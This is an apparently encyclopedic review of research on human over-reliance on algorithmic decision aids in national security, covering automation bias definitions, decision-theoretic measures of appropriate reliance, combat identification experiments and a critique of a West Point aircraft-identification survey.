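# Over-reliance on algorithmic decision aids in national security decisions

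## What over-reliance on a decision aid means

Over-reliance on a decision aid means depending on software's advice more than its reliability and the consequences of a mistake justify. For example, an air-defence operator may have less than a minute to decide whether an unknown aircraft on the radar is friendly or hostile. From its speed, height and course, the operator first judges it friendly, but the software marks it as hostile. Whether the operator should switch depends on how often the software is right about aircraft like this one, how often the operator is, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Researchers who study over-reliance examine what people in this position actually do, and how to tell whether they relied on the software too much.

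A decision aid is software that gives a person information or a recommendation, which the person may accept or reject. Armed forces usually call it a decision-support system. Some weapons select targets themselves: a munition may circle over an area, search it and strike whatever fits its target description. With an aid, a person still has to decide before any action is taken. That difference can become very small if the person accepts every recommendation within seconds. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that the main risk of military AI comes from how people use and over-rely on such systems, more than from the autonomy of the machines. Besides identifying aircraft, armed forces and intelligence services use decision aids to sort surveillance data, propose targets and summarise reports for analysts.

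### From the cockpit to air defence

The idea came from aviation. In a simulated engine fire that Mosier and colleagues ran in 1992, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots followed this advice, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, credits Mosier and Skitka with coining the term "automation bias" in 1996. They meant the tendency to use a machine's prompt as a heuristic, or effort-saving shortcut, in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing".

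A year later, Parasuraman and Riley contrasted over-reliance, which they called misuse, with disuse, in which people neglect automation, commonly after false alarms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

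Over-reliance produces two sorts of error. The pilots who shut down the healthy engine made a commission error, which means they acted on wrong advice. The crew of the Royal Majesty made an omission error, which is a failure to act because the automation gave no warning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in an experiment they published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six more. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never would.

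Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. The aid improved overall performance, with 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events compared with 83.68 without it, but it also caused errors that unaided students rarely made. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82%, when by Skitka's calculation it gave correct directives 94% of the time.

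Errors are unusually easy to identify in this design because the same screen showed a gauge that was always correct. Radar operators in air defence have no such gauge, so it would be harder to condemn them for following wrong advice at a similar rate.

In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second crew member nor putting the word "Verify" on each directive measurably changed omission or commission errors. Explaining both kinds of error beforehand and instructing students to verify reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors.

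People can also rely too little on a decision aid. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even where it outperformed human judgement. Other researchers use the term for accepting an algorithm's advice less often than the same advice from a human, which can include cases where the human's advice is just as good.

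Dzindolet and colleagues report both over-reliance and under-reliance on an aid in much the same task. Participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides of terrain, each shown for about three-quarters of a second. When participants saw the aid's answer first, they erred on 27% of the slides where the aid was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, whether the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. In companion studies, participants answered before seeing the aid's answer. They then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons, and 81% of those who knew the aid had done far better still chose their own.

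Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that advice leads to misuse when given first and to disuse when given second, but the comparison is loose because the first experiment counted errors slide by slide and the others recorded a single choice at the end. The gap between 27% and 13% shows only that the aid had some influence, because anyone who gives an aid any weight, even exactly the right weight, will err more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

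By 2004 Cummings was applying the term "automation bias" to the Patriot missile batteries that had shot down friendly aircraft the year before. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also studied US Army and Navy air defence, alongside Tesla's driver-assistance software and airliners. Diplomats have since adopted the term. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes two documents that use it. The Political Declaration on military AI urges states to train personnel to mitigate automation bias, and a provisional United Nations text of May 2025 on autonomous weapons calls for measures to detect and correct it. The study also suggests two reasons why officers might be especially prone to the bias. The pace of battle presses them to hand decisions over, and those who know their own limits well may expect too much of a machine that promises greater accuracy. Neither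 quoted passage defines automation bias, and researchers use at least four definitions.

### Four definitions

Under the process definition, which is the original one, automation bias means using the aid's output in place of careful checking. An operator who reads "hostile" on the display and fires without looking at the aircraft's height and course shows automation bias. For Jovchevski and colleagues, the concept also requires that the operator could in practice have reached evidence against the advice, given their workload and training. Two people may therefore make the same mistake and only one of them be biased, because only one had access to an instrument that contradicted the aid. To apply this definition, a researcher has to know what the person looked at, which a record of decisions alone does not show.

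Most recent experiments define over-reliance by outcome, counting the times a person follows wrong advice. If the software wrongly labels an airliner hostile and the operator agrees, that counts as one instance. These instances are easy to count, but it is less clear what the count means, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) show in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the aid gives the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. Ten of the studies follow a scheme that counts this as over-reliance, although the aid changed nothing. Another ten follow a scheme that excludes this case because it scores only disagreement trials, in which the advice contradicts the person's first answer. A third scheme uses the term "beneficial over-reliance" for a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one on correct advice, a label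 that would make no sense under the other two.

On the calibration definition, over-reliance means relying on an aid more than its reliability warrants. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, a rational person relies on an aid when doing so gives the better expected result, and relying on it when ignoring it would have been better is misuse. An operator who is right nine times in ten but always defers to software that is right seven times in ten over-relies in this sense, if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Heavy reliance can be appropriate. Kahn notes that the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer controls the aircraft more safely than they can. A person can also follow wrong advice without over-relying, since even an excellent aid is sometimes wrong. Calculating how much reliance is warranted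 requires figures for both the aid and the person.

Under the comparative definition, an operator over-relies on software if they accept its call of "hostile" but would question the same call from a colleague. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment of this type by Klingbeil and others, in which players of a trust game first judged whether a partner would cooperate. Among players who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway. This rose to 44% among those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI, while labelling the advice as a human expert's had no significant effect. Only the label differed, so the result is fairly clean evidence of a preference for machines. It cannot show that the preference is a mistake, because people should prefer the machine when it is the better adviser.

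Papers sometimes mix these definitions. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes over-reliance as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities, which is the calibration definition, but also includes accepting incorrect outputs, which is the outcome definition. When it counts over-reliance in a database of AI incidents, it counts cases in which people relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation, which is closest to the process definition.

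### When the advice happens to be right

Suppose the operator fires on the software's identification without checking further, and the aircraft is an enemy bomber. By the outcome definition, nothing has gone wrong. By Mosier and Skitka's 1996 wording, the operator was still biased, because the bias is the shortcut itself. Two years later, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used the term for the omission and commission errors that result from the shortcut. By that wording the operator was not biased, because the shortcut led to no error.

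Jovchevski and colleagues ask what is wrong with automation bias. They argue mostly from cases that end in error, but they find the fault in how the person decides, so their answer should also apply when the decision turns out to be right. They distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never consults the evidence against the advice, from strong automation bias, in which the person considers that evidence but defers to the machine anyway. They regard weak bias as negligence because it exposes other people to a risk that ordinary care would have avoided, even if no harm results.

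One of their two objections to strong bias is that it compromises the person's autonomy. In their example, a radiologist sees an irregular nodule in a heavy smoker's lung and judges it suspicious, but discharges the patient because the software classifies it as benign. The radiologist acts against his own belief. They concede that this argument does not apply to someone who is unsure and trusts the software more. In that case, they look at whether the trust weakens as the software's errors accumulate.

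The other charge is that the person fails in a duty. Where lives are at stake, a human is kept in the decision to justify it with reasons specific to the case. The system's general reliability is a reason to trust it, but on this view that reason alone cannot fulfil the duty.

The two kinds of reason may not be so easy to separate. If the software is right about 95% of such aircraft, its verdict is evidence about this one, and possibly better evidence than a blurred radar return. Jovchevski and colleagues partly answer this objection. They write that deference is not inherently wrong and may be rational where a system far outperforms people at a task they cannot check. They also allow that a person may follow the advice after critical reflection. They therefore condemn only setting aside contrary evidence because of the software's general record, without weighing that evidence in the case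 at hand.

Their use of the experimental evidence fits this rather badly. They cite a study by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with an aid and switched from their own assessment to the aid's in 67. The switch improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct evaluation with an erroneous one in the other 38. Only those 38 count as strong automation bias. But if the fault lies in how people decide, some of the 29 were presumably just as faulty, and no one can tell which from the result.

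### Why security decisions are hard to study

Every definition except the comparative one depends in some way on knowing the right answer, or at least how often the aid is right. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that earlier research mostly covered fields with clear standards of correctness, such as medicine and programming, and that over-reliance is harder to detect in areas without them, such as personal and ethical advice. In security work, a right answer usually exists, but it may emerge months after the decision or stay classified, or the evidence for it may be destroyed along with the target.

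The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Dzindolet and colleagues told their participants that missing a soldier and seeing one who wasn't there were equally serious. But an operator who fires on a friendly aircraft kills an allied crew, while one who holds fire on an attacker may lose the people the battery defends. Someone who follows a doubtful warning may be weighing those losses sensibly, yet if the warning is wrong, the decision would be counted as over-reliance by any measure that only tallies how often people follow wrong advice.

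*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* notes that no algorithm can always give the correct response, because its designers cannot foresee every condition, and applies this point to weapons control. An enemy has every reason to create conditions the designers did not foresee, using decoys or false identification signals, so an aid that was reliable in testing may not be reliable against an enemy who has studied it.

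Experimenters can avoid much of this by simulating the task, because they then know the truth and set the aid's errors themselves. But the participants rarely do such work for a living. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or crowd workers.

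## Measuring reliance against how often the aid is right

In a simulated task, experimenters can calculate how much people should rely on the aid. For a choice between two answers, such as friendly or hostile, the simplest calculation uses only two figures. The aid's reliability, r, is how often it is right on the cases people use it for. The person's own accuracy, h, is how often the person is right without the aid.

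### When the person and the aid disagree

If the aid agrees with the person's first answer, there is usually nothing left to decide. If it disagrees, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two answers. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that the person is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the aid gets wrong than on any others. The probability that only the aid is right is then r(1 − h), and the probability that only the person is right is h(1 − r). When they disagree, the aid is therefore right with probability

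r(1 − h) / [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)].

When the aid and the person disagree, the aid is more likely to be right if r(1 − h) > h(1 − r), where r is the aid's accuracy and h is the person's. Multiplying out gives r − rh > h − rh, so the condition is r > h. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the person knows nothing else about the case, the best policy is to follow the aid in every disagreement if it is more accurate than the person, and in none if it is less accurate.

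Suppose an operator who is right 75% of the time and an aid that is right 90% of the time judge the same 1,000 aircraft. Both are right on 675 and both are wrong on 25. They disagree on the other 300, where the aid is right in 225 cases and the operator in 75. An operator who always follows the aid gets 900 answers right, and one who never does gets 750. One who tosses a coin at each disagreement gets 825 on average.

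The aid is right in three-quarters of the disagreements, but following its advice in three-quarters of them gives only 862.5, because the operator cannot tell in which ones it is right.

| Policy on the 300 disagreements | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 900 | 75 | 0 |
| Follow three-quarters at random | 862.5 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
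| Follow half at random | 825 | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| Never follow | 750 | 0 | 225 |

Operators get the most answers right under the policy that also leads them to follow the most wrong advice. Ranking these four policies by how little wrong advice operators follow would reverse their order by accuracy, so a count of such errors cannot by itself show over-reliance. Scoring schemes that also count cases where the operator and the aid gave the same wrong answer add 25 to every row, so even an operator who never changed an answer would appear to over-rely 25 times.

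### Shared errors and doubtful cases

The operator's and the aid's errors are unlikely to be independent in air defence, because a damaged transponder or an odd flight path can mislead both. Suppose that both are wrong about 75 of the 1,000 aircraft instead of 25, while each is as accurate overall as before. They now disagree on only 200, and the aid is right in 175 of those, or 87.5%. The rule about r and h still holds because, however the errors overlap, the cases only the aid gets right outnumber those only the operator gets right by 150, the difference between their total numbers of correct answers.

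Agreement between the operator and the aid is less reliable when they share errors. When their errors were independent, they were right in 96% of the cases where they agreed (675 out of 700). With the shared errors, they were right in 91% (725 out of 800). Requiring a human to confirm the software's identification therefore gives less protection if the same things mislead both.

The rule needs another change when the operator can tell which cases are doubtful. Suppose half of the 1,000 aircraft give clear radar returns and half give blurred ones, and the operator is right 95% of the time on clear returns and 55% of the time on blurred ones. The operator's overall accuracy is still 75%. If the aid is right 90% of the time on both kinds, the operator should keep their own first answer on clear returns and follow the aid on blurred ones. This gives 925 correct answers, more than either the aid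 or the operator would get alone.

There are still 300 disagreements, of which 70 concern clear returns and 230 blurred ones. The aid is right in about 32% of the clear disagreements and 88% of the blurred ones. An operator who follows the aid in all 300 now relies on it too much, even though it is more accurate than the operator overall. The appropriate share is 77%, which means following the aid only in the 230 blurred disagreements. This depends on the operator's sense of doubt being accurate. An operator who feels sure about the wrong half of the cases would do better to follow the aid every time.

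### Costs and base rates

So far, shooting down a friendly aircraft has counted as no worse than missing an enemy. To drop that assumption, let p be the probability that the target is hostile. A strike then has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong strike, and holding fire has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed enemy. The operator should strike only if p is greater than

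cost of a wrong strike / (cost of a wrong strike + cost of a missed enemy).

If a wrong strike is as bad as a missed enemy, striking is the better choice when the probability that the target is an enemy is above 0.5. This threshold rises to 0.9 if a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed enemy, and falls to 0.2 if a missed enemy is four times as bad as a wrong strike.

In the original example of 1,000 aircraft, errors are independent and there is no information about which returns are clear. If half the aircraft are hostile, and operator and aid are each as accurate on hostile aircraft as on friendly ones, then an aircraft that the aid calls "hostile" and the operator first thought "friendly" has a 75% probability of being hostile. With a threshold of 0.9 for firing, the operator should reject that advice and fire only when both say "hostile". On average, this policy gives 825 correct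 answers and follows the aid in half of the disagreements. Settling each disagreement by tossing a coin gives the same averages, but it leads to 87.5 wrong strikes instead of 12.5. If a missed enemy counts as one unit of harm and a wrong strike as nine, the total harm is 275 units for the cautious policy, 875 for the coin, and 500 for always following the aid.

The same arithmetic can justify following an aid that is less accurate than the operator. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, a warning that contradicts the operator's judgement is correct one time in three. That is above the threshold of one in five that applies when missing an attacker is four times as bad as a wrong strike. No experiment can establish how much worse one error is than the other, so researchers who claim that people relied too much have to state the ratio they assume.

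The share of targets that are hostile, known as the base rate, can matter even more. Suppose software screens 10,000 people, of whom 1%, or 100, are hostile. It flags 90% of the hostile people and correctly clears 90% of the others. It therefore flags 90 hostile people and 990 who are not hostile, so only about 8% of the people it flags are hostile. The software is still right about 90% of all the people it screens. (Software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99%.)

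An analyst who approves a strike on a flagged person because the system is "90% accurate" has confused the share of hostile people who are flagged with the share of flagged people who are hostile. If 1% of the people screened are hostile, and the system flags 90% of them and 10% of everyone else, only about 8% of flagged people are hostile. If a second, equally accurate check with independent errors also flags the person, the probability that they are hostile rises to 45%. It rises less if the two checks share errors. Even 8% may justify looking at someone more closely, since a mistake then does much less harm than a mistaken strike.

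### What the usual measures miss

The switching rate is the share of cases in which a person changes their first answer after seeing the advice. An experiment in which West Point cadets and members of the public identified aircraft used this measure. The rate measures how much the advice influenced people, but whether that was too much depends on r, h and the costs. The coin-tosser and the cautious operator illustrate this, since both switch on half of their disagreements. If one group is less accurate than another without help, its members should switch more often, so a higher rate may only mean that they know their limits.

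Researchers give a fuller picture of reliance when they report both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Both counts also depend on how often the experimenter makes the aid fail. If half of the advice on a two-way choice is wrong, people who do better than chance unaided and cannot tell good advice from bad should ignore the aid. The same people might be right to follow a more accurate aid in operational use.

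When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. An analyst who first estimates 40 vehicles, sees the software's figure of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The best weight depends on the size of the analyst's and the software's typical errors. If the software's typical error is half the analyst's, and their errors are unbiased and uncorrelated, the best weight is 0.8. An average weight of 0.5 can also come from a group in which half the people ignored the advice and half adopted it outright. The measure is undefined when the first estimate matches the advice.

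Signal detection theory describes a soldier's decisions with two numbers, calculated from the hit rate (the share of enemies the soldier shoots at) and the false alarm rate (the share of friends the soldier shoots at). Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the soldier tells enemies from friends, and the criterion, c, measures how much evidence the soldier requires before shooting. The formulas are d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) and c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A soldier who shoots at 90% of enemies and 10% of friends has a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of zero. Another who shoots at 98% of enemies and 30% of friends has almost the same d′ but a c of about −0.8, which means the second soldier tells enemies from friends about as well but requires less evidence before shooting.

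*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes an experiment in which something similar happened without any aid. Twenty-eight Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village in four rounds, meeting 12 possible targets in each. When their instructions described a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts, but they were not significantly better at identifying real enemies and made marginally more false alarms.

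The best criterion depends on how common enemies are and how heavily each error is penalised, so researchers can calculate it and compare it with what people do. But participants may weigh the errors differently from the experimenter. Someone who hates the idea of shooting a comrade, even in a game, will hold fire more often than the scoring warrants, which would look like a misjudgement of the aid in the results.

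### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that depend on knowing the person's first answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes them. When the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches. When the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps that answer.

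For the operator with 300 disagreements, the first measure covers 225 cases and the second covers 75. An operator who always follows the aid scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who tosses a coin averages 50% on both. Anyone who follows advice at random, at whatever rate, has scores that add up to 100% on average, so a higher total is a sign that the person can tell good advice from bad. The operator who follows the aid only on blurred returns scores 90% and 63%, a total of 153%.

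The two scores do not determine the best balance between them. In this example, a percentage point of relative AI reliance adds three times as many correct answers as a point of relative self-reliance, because it applies to three times as many cases. The framework also defines appropriate reliance only where the person and the aid together outperform either one alone. An operator who cannot tell clear returns from blurred ones can do no better than the aid's 900. Always following the aid is then the best available policy, but it does not meet the framework's definition of appropriate reliance.

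*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in earlier research. Teams of people and AI systems often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on it too little. But some of the same studies find that most of the lost performance comes from people accepting wrong recommendations, which researchers usually call over-reliance. Guo and colleagues think the usual definition confuses how often people follow the aid with whether they follow it at the right times.

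One framework defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information about each case, knows how likely each recommendation is to be right, and picks the better one. The ideal decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one, and anyone above it over-relies. The scoring can count some errors as worse than others.

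The 1,000 aircraft with clear and blurred returns show how this works. The better of operator and aid alone scores 900, which Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline. The ideal decision-maker scores 925, the rational benchmark, and follows the aid in 77% of disagreements. Any shortfall from 925 then has two parts:

- Reliance loss is the part that comes from following the aid too often or too rarely. To find it, researchers calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the aid exactly as often as the person did.
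- Discrimination loss is the rest, and it comes from following the aid on the wrong cases.

An operator who over-relies on the aid can outscore one who relies on it at the appropriate level. An operator who always follows the aid scores 900 and loses 25 answers, all through over-reliance. An operator who follows it in 77% of disagreements, exactly the appropriate level, but picks those disagreements at random scores 865 and loses 60 answers, all through poor discrimination.

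Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed data from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had speculated that explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it lowered their performance far more. If that is right, telling people to trust the AI less would have barely improved their results.

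The other two reanalyses gave less clear results. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from considering their answers as well as the AI's. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap explaining its prediction, and a similar reliance loss. This is slightly puzzling, because the accuracy figure is the same for every review and cannot by itself show which predictions to doubt. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

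The size of these losses depends on an estimate of what the ideal decision-maker could have known. Each review or defendant's profile may be unique, so researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right about that exact case. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that in effect treats each outcome as known. In the aircraft example, this would raise the benchmark from 925 to 975 and count the extra 50 answers as losses, although no operator could reach 975 without hindsight. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to get a lower bound. They also acknowledge that the framework covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, and that discrimination loss can come from misjudging either the AI or oneself.

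*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice based on several kinds of data, shown to participants either as one combined recommendation or separately for each kind. Plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for combined advice and 3.8 points for separate advice. According to the paper, this is not evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

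An operator can produce this sort of gain by following the aid more often, regardless of whether its advice is right. The operator who stops tossing a coin and always follows the aid goes from 825 correct answers to 900. If appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, it has risen by 7.5 percentage points, although the operator is no better at judging the advice. Raees and Papangelis note that little research has examined whether the competing measures agree or are valid across fields.

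### Combat identification experiments

The results of the camouflaged-soldier experiment in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) look different when compared with these benchmarks. In the experiment, 91 students each viewed 226 slides. Those with an aid made errors on 27% of the slides where it was wrong and 13% of the slides where it was right, and the paper concludes from these rates that misuse was more common than disuse.

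If those average rates held for the students whose aid was right 90% of the time, they would have made about six errors on the 23 or so slides where the aid was wrong, and about 26 on the 203 where it was right. Their accuracy would have been about 86%, lower than if they had copied the aid every time. At the same rates, students with the 60% aid would have been about 81% accurate, far better than if they had copied it. Misuse had the higher rate, but for users of the 90% aid, about four times as many errors would have gone against correct advice as matched wrong advice.

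Bryant summarises work in which Wang, Jamieson and Hollands directly compared people's behaviour with a calculated optimum. They studied a device with two parts, an interrogator on the soldier's rifle and a transponder on the helmet of each friendly soldier. The interrogator sends out a laser signal, and a working transponder replies, which identifies the target as a friend. If there is no reply, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

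How readily a soldier should shoot at a silent target depends on how often silent targets are enemies. To use illustrative figures, if 80% are enemies and the rest are friends, the odds are four to one. If shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy, the soldier should shoot unless the target's appearance is more than four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. If only 60% are enemies, the odds are three to two, and much weaker signs of a friend should be enough to hold fire. The researchers calculated the best criterion for each condition from the share of enemies and the payoffs, and compared it with the criterion participants used. Participants who were readier to shoot at silent targets than the best criterion warranted were over-relying on the device.

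Participants had difficulty estimating how reliable the system was. Those who believed it was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but belief and reliance were not closely correlated. Bryant infers that belief affects reliance through trust, although correlations alone cannot establish that. Telling participants the system's true reliability led to appropriate trust and reliance, which is fairly direct evidence that at least some over-reliance and under-reliance comes from not knowing the system's reliability.

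A second experiment varied how participants activated the device and how it gave feedback. These changes affected how much people trusted the device but generally not how much they relied on it, so a trust questionnaire is a doubtful substitute for observing reliance directly. The third experiment compared ways of displaying reliability. Participants' sensitivity improved when a graphic faded as reliability fell, and combining the reliability display with the identification produced more appropriate reliance than showing them separately.

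Information about individual cases does not always help. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) report that people relied less on advice the automation marked as low-confidence, but that the confidence information had no net effect on the outcomes they measured. Greater transparency about the automation did help people use it more accurately and reach correct decisions faster.

In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had 24 people play an infantry soldier in a first-person simulation, shooting at enemies and sparing friends. They played without an aid, with a rifle-mounted identification device, and with a hand-held tracker that showed where friendly soldiers were. Both aids raised the hit rate and lowered the rate of shooting at friends. Participants leaned towards shooting when they had the tracker and towards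 holding fire in the other two conditions.

Leaning towards shooting makes sense if the tracker is accurate, because a figure who does not appear on it is probably an enemy. In a second experiment, also with 24 people, Bryant and Smith delayed the tracker's updates by ten seconds. Participants still leaned strongly towards shooting, and they shot at significantly more friends, whether or not anyone had told them about the delay. This looks like over-reliance by the calibration definition, because people continued to shoot readily even though the information had become less reliable.

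Disclosure worked for the rifle-mounted device in Wang, Jamieson and Hollands's experiment but failed here. One possible reason is that soldiers can use a reliability figure directly to decide how readily to shoot, whereas if they know only that a map is ten seconds old, they must first work out for themselves where each friend might have moved.

In the delay experiment, the hit rate did not fall significantly, so the harm was to friendly targets. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a similar asymmetry among 12 soldiers who used an identification system that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets they engaged, and the effect varied with visibility, but it had no significant effect on how many threats they missed. Devices that identify friends may produce this pattern because a failure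 leaves a friend unmarked, which makes them look more like an enemy. A single reliability figure, r, hides this asymmetry, as does any measure of over-reliance that counts engaging a friend and missing a threat as the same mistake.

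## Aircraft identification by the public and by West Point cadets

Two survey experiments put people in roughly the position of the air-defence operator in the earlier examples. The first involved about 9,000 members of the public, and the second involved 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point. Both groups did the same task, so future officers can be compared with civilians.

Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by three features: wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They first practised on five images, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and found out after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more images. Some features were hard to see in the first five of these, but participants could still find the right answer by comparing the image with a guide. In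 the last five, one feature was completely hidden, so participants could not be sure of the answer.

After each first answer, participants usually received a second identification from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the survey called a member of their team. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still being tested. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one trial in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

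The survey randomized whether the advice was right, so advisers with extensive testing and advisers still in testing were both right about half the time. Participants did not know this and had almost no way of finding out, because they got feedback only in the practice rounds.

### Switching in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the first experiment. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Australia. In Russia and China they surveyed only urban adults. Their main measure, the switching rate, averaged 23% of the trials with advice.

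That rate covers all trials, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Because the advice was random, it contradicted about half of the first answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. If participants changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in about 46% of disagreements. If some also changed answers that the adviser had confirmed, perhaps by clicking carelessly, the true figure is lower.

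Participants who did better in practice switched their answers less often. When the adviser was an AI, those who got none of the five practice images right switched over 25% of the time, compared with about 18% for those who got all five right. It is sensible for people who perform worse to rely more on advice. Participants also switched more on harder images and when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, though that description made little difference to how people with below-average trust in AI treated the algorithm.

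Participants switched most often when advised by a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI. The results therefore do not show a general preference for machines. One regression shows that AI advice raised switching by 4.5 percentage points, but its 90,160 observations include about 10,000 trials without advice, in which nobody could switch. Those trials are all counted as non-AI, which would produce a gap of about that size even if people treated the two advisers identically.

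Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. They measured knowledge with two quiz questions, familiarity by asking how people had come across AI, and experience by asking about programming and use of applications such as translation software. They combined the three into an index.

| Background measure | Switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
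|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These are the model's predictions for switching after AI advice, with other characteristics held at their averages. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the rise and fall to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should because they have learned what it can do and where it fails.

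### Does the curve show over-reliance?

The data follow the pattern that Horowitz and Kahn predicted when they preregistered the study. But Horowitz and Kahn define automation bias as relying on AI more than its reliability warrants, and a switching rate does not measure that without a benchmark. Two benchmarks are available, and they lead to opposite conclusions.

One standard is the adviser's true reliability, which was about 50%. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, or 53%. If participants were about that accurate in the timed rounds, and could not tell good advice from bad, they should have ignored the adviser. By this standard every group over-relied, including the people with the least background, whom Horowitz and Kahn regard as relatively averse to AI. The effect on accuracy was small, though. Each switch in a disagreement lowered the chance of being right from 53% to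 47%, so a switching rate of 23% would have meant between one and two fewer correct answers in every hundred trials.

The other benchmark is the reliability that participants had reason to expect. Someone who got two or three of the five practice images right, about what guessing would achieve, could reasonably expect an extensively tested algorithm to do better. If participants assumed it was right 80% of the time, then r is well above h, and they should have followed it in every disagreement, which means switching in about 50% of all trials. By this standard, every group relied on the AI too little, and the people in the middle of the familiarity scale, at 29%, came closest to the right amount.

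Neither benchmark produces a progression from aversion through bias to appropriate reliance. It is hard to see why a switching rate of 19% would count as aversion and one of 22% as appropriate reliance. On the combined index, people with the most background even switched less than those with the least, the reverse of what a progression from aversion to appropriate reliance would imply. Horowitz and Kahn could reply that they call these groups only relatively averse or relatively over-reliant. That is fair, but then the curve describes how much people relied on AI without establishing whether they relied on it too much.

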